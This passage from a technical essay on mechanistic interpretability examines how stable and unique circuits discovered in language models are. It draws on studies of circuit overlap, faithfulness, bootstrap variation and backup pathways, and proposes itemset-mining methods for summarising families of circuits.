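| Nodes in the model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between the circuits of two tasks (Jaccard) | 0.56 | near zero for most pairs |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The neuron circuits have almost no overlap, except those for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two science exams from the same benchmark.

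If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the nodes, practically no node would reach a support of 50%. Even the 3.9% for neurons is therefore well above chance, and ablating those few recurring neurons usually hurt performance on the task. But these neurons account for only a small part of what the model does on any one prompt. Circuits of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results, with only slightly more recurrence.

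The overlap of 0.56 needs a more careful null model. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 MLP blocks, a prompt's circuit has about 23 components. Over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits for the Gemma models were MLP blocks. Two circuits of 23 MLP blocks each, chosen at random from the 26, would share about 20, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.79. So a high overlap may show little more than the method's tendency to select MLP blocks.

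Some components, mostly MLP blocks, appear in circuits for many tasks, much as bread and milk appear in many shopping baskets. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. A component that appears in every circuit has high support but a lift of 1 with every task. Its presence therefore doesn't distinguish addition from a science question, though it may still be necessary for both.

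Changing the method also changed the circuits more than changing the task did. For the same task, EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, produced component circuits with an overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

### One task can need several circuits

Averaging over prompts can combine separate mechanisms without any sign that it has. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing addition with entity binding, a task where the model has to remember which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit ablated.

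| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is highly faithful, but 15% of its edges came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the entity-binding circuit. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that all the prompts use the same mechanism.

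The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the syntax or the number of people in a sentence. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in three models. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on each other's variants. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%.

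A failure here means any loss larger than sampling noise, even a small one. Some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

Structural overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

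Rai and colleagues separate the mechanisms by clustering the prompts on their edge scores before averaging, then finding one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses, which seems right, since clustering returns groups whether or not the model processes them differently. Frequent itemsets could produce similar hypotheses. If one set of edges appears together on 40% of the prompts and another set on most of the rest, it makes sense to look for a separate circuit for each group of prompts.

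### How much a circuit changes with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the particular prompts. When they calculated the effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. The standard deviation often exceeded the average when they used edge attribution patching instead.

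Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, then averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. But even a small error can move an edge across the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit, so the circuit can change a lot when many edges have similar scores near the cutoff.

To see how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap: they drew 100 samples of prompts with replacement from the original dataset and ran circuit discovery on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the overlap between two such circuits was 0.56. The overlap was about 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. This is surprising, because we would expect new data to cause at least as much variation as resampling old data. The averages aren't fully comparable, since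 one of the three tasks had no paraphrases.

Changing the settings could matter even more. On a task about comparing years, one combination of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a circuit whose overlap with a typical circuit was only 0.086. The IOI results on the same model are harder to interpret because the circuits, which had 3 to 12 edges, gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability in circuits that match the model this poorly doesn't tell us much about circuits that match it well.

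Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8. A fixed threshold penalizes small circuits, since two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of 0.75. Reporting the share of bootstrap circuits that contain each edge would be more informative, because it would show whether the whole circuit is unstable or only some of its edges are. In either case, the variation could come from too few prompts or a rough approximation, which the dead salmon paper would call estimation error, so it doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct.

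### Testing a single circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to turn the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They devised three strict ones:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The researchers allowed a deviation of 10 percentage points.
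- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter. To see what an irrelevant edge does, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. An edge fails if they can reject the hypothesis that removing it changes more than removing 90% of the random edges does.

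They applied the tests to two synthetic circuits, known to be correct because a compiler had written them into the model, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (two circuits) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (repeating earlier text) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable) | fail | fail | unclear |
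| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (comparing years) | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the circuit is minimal according to the paper's main text but not according to its appendix, which reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from random ones.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a circuit than it sounds, because the null hypothesis in all three is that the circuit is good. A circuit passes when the data don't show a fault, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a bad circuit. The Bonferroni correction across edges also makes a circuit more likely to pass, because it reduces the risk of wrongly calling an edge unnecessary by requiring stronger evidence. In pattern mining, by contrast, the same correction usually makes accepting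 false patterns less likely.

Failing the equivalence test can also be misleading, because the test ignores the size of each difference. A circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every prompt would fail. The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24% of prompts and the other three circuits did so on 10% or fewer, but these percentages don't measure how far behind the circuits were.

Although the IOI and greater-than circuits failed, they were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Both also had more edges than they needed, since removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges or half of the greater-than circuit's edges hardly changed the circuit's faithfulness.

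### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

The circuits described so far differ because of noise, settings or prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately search for different circuits for the same task. Their program finds one circuit, then searches for another while penalizing every edge it has already used. They set all edges outside a circuit to zero, so the circuit has to work on its own.

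In GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits that each chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, out of about 32,500. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmark tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%. They conclude that a task has no unique mechanism and that each circuit is one valid version among many.

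The low overlap is good evidence against calling any one of these subgraphs "the" circuit, but weaker evidence that the circuits have nothing important in common. The overlap is above chance, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The real circuits shared twice as many, even though the program was designed to keep them apart.

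They also ran the search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in every IOI circuit (a support of 100%, in pattern mining terms), while 7,382 appeared in at least one. This ratio will look small for almost any collection, because adding a circuit can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. If each circuit were an independent random 3% of the edges, the chance of any edge appearing in all 20 would be less than one in 10²⁵. That null model is too simple, since any working circuit needs some edge from the input. But an 11-edge intersection of IOI circuits got over 90% of IOI prompts right by itself, which looks very much like a common core.

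Removing the first of the two large circuits suggests the same thing. The rest of the model still contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet it does no better than guessing. The second circuit can't simply take over, either because it needs the 96 edges it shares with the first or because the other edges left in the model interfere with it.

### Backup pathways

Chen and colleagues reduced the common core further, to three edges that run from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. These three edges alone were enough to answer 86.7% of prompts correctly. In the full model, removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. A researcher who ablated only one edge at a time would have concluded that none of the three mattered.

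The original work on IOI found something similar in GPT-2 Small, where some heads did little until the main heads were ablated and then took over part of their function. Later work called this kind of compensation the hydra effect. Chen and colleagues argue that their finding is different because the alternative circuits are already active during normal operation. Their main test can't settle this because it zeroes more than 95% of the model's edges, and a circuit that works under those conditions might contribute little when the rest of the model is active.

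Their claim that no edge is indispensable also depends on how they define the task. Removing all three core edges from the IOI circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and when they banned those edges from the search, they found no circuit for IOI as a whole with accuracy above 80%. They found good circuits without the core only after splitting IOI into two templates that differ in the order of the names. This fits Rai and colleagues' finding that one task can contain several mechanisms.

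### Does theory predict many circuits?

Chen and colleagues also offer a counting proof that low-overlap circuits should exist. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must have nearly the same output. With enough circuits, some pair with nearly the same output will share few edges.

The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Each edge adds its contribution to the output, with no normalization layers to rescale the total.
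- The combined effect of the edges is approximately linear.
- The model prefers its answer by a clear margin on every prompt, so a small change in output can't alter the answer.
- Each circuit's output is already close to the full model's.

The last one matters most, because counting shows only that two circuits match, and two useless circuits could match just as well as two good ones.

The number of distinguishable outputs also grows exponentially with the number of prompts, while the number of circuits stays fixed. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP block, so GPT-2 Small would have 156 edges and at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If we could distinguish ten levels of output on each prompt, the argument would guarantee a match between circuits on at most 45 prompts. The finer graph used in the experiments has many more edges, so the guarantee would cover more prompts,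 but it would still fail once there were enough of them. The experiments are therefore better evidence for multiple circuits than the theorem is.

### Different edges, same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret structural differences differently in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran each of these five conditions three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

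The circuits depended slightly on word frequency. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. By itself, this difference might suggest that the model has separate machinery for rare and common words.

To test that, Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in, again a support count. They started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. If those extra edges were specialized, they should have helped mainly on their own band. Instead, their average benefit on the other bands was 81–97% of their benefit on their own. Only 1–2% of these edges appeared in all three repeated runs, so most were probably artifacts of the search.

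Accuracy depended heavily on the support threshold. Edges present in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Edges present in most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions would have discarded much of the mechanism, perhaps because a noisy search often misses an edge in one of them.

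A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect specialization. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules that used different components, and their method found the difference. Their conclusion covers only connections between whole components, so rare and common words might still use different features within the same head.

They also show that an evaluation can easily hide such differences. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, not just the selected edges. This practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, and it helps explain why circuits that look similar as lists of components can look very different as lists of edges. The paired circuits in Chen and colleagues' experiments also shared far more nodes than edges.

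A difference in structure between two circuits is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative. By this test, the mechanism in the copying task stayed the same when word frequency changed, but the mechanism in entity binding often changed with the position of the queried object.

### Reporting a class of circuits

If many circuits explain a task equally well, a researcher could report the whole class instead of an arbitrary member. Itemset mining can do this by putting itemsets that occur in exactly the same rows into one class and representing the class by its largest member, called a closed itemset. Each class has a single largest member because the union of any two itemsets in it also occurs in those rows.

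Faithful circuits don't combine this way. Suppose a model has three components, A, B and D, whose effects add up. A and D each raise the score of the right answer by 2, and B lowers it by 2, so the full model's score is 2.

| Circuit | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 2 | 1 |
| {D} | 2 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 |
| {A, D} | 4 | 2 |
| {A, B, D} | 2 | 1 |

The circuits {A} and {D} are disjoint and both perfectly faithful, but their union gives twice the correct score. Adding B to {A} makes the circuit unfaithful, and then adding D makes it faithful again. The largest faithful circuit is always the full model, so a "closed circuit" would be uninformative. The smallest faithful circuits are more useful, but there can be many.

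The example also rules out Apriori's shortcut of skipping every extension of a set that fails the test. A program that skipped the extensions of {A, B} because {A, B} is unfaithful would miss a faithful circuit. Shi and colleagues saw similar behavior in a real circuit. The IOI circuit's faithfulness went up and down as they removed edges, and they noted that GPT-2 Small has heads that make the right answer less likely. When they patched in activations from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model.

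Researchers can still apply itemset mining to a table where each row is a faithful circuit and each item is an edge. Support in this table cannot rise as a set grows, so closed itemsets can summarize it. For 20 IOI circuits, the summary might list the edges that all 20 share, then a larger set that 12 share, and so on. The researcher would then have to test each set in the model, because edges shared by many faithful circuits may not form a faithful circuit on their own.

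The same table could help find backup pathways. Two edges that perform the same function might rarely appear in the same circuit, much as a general latent rarely fires alongside a latent that absorbs it. The circuits should come from random restarts, since a penalty on overlap would create such pairs artificially. Twenty circuits would be too few. If two edges each appear in ten of them and never together, the p-value is about 0.000005, but a Bonferroni correction over all pairs of 32,500 edges requires about 10⁻¹⁰. Reaching that threshold takes nearly 40 circuits, even in the ideal case where each edge appears in half of them. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their whole extraction pipeline, or roughly ten per circuit, so 40 runs would be feasible for a small model. The researcher could then ablate the edges in each candidate pair separately and together to test whether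 one compensates when the other is removed.
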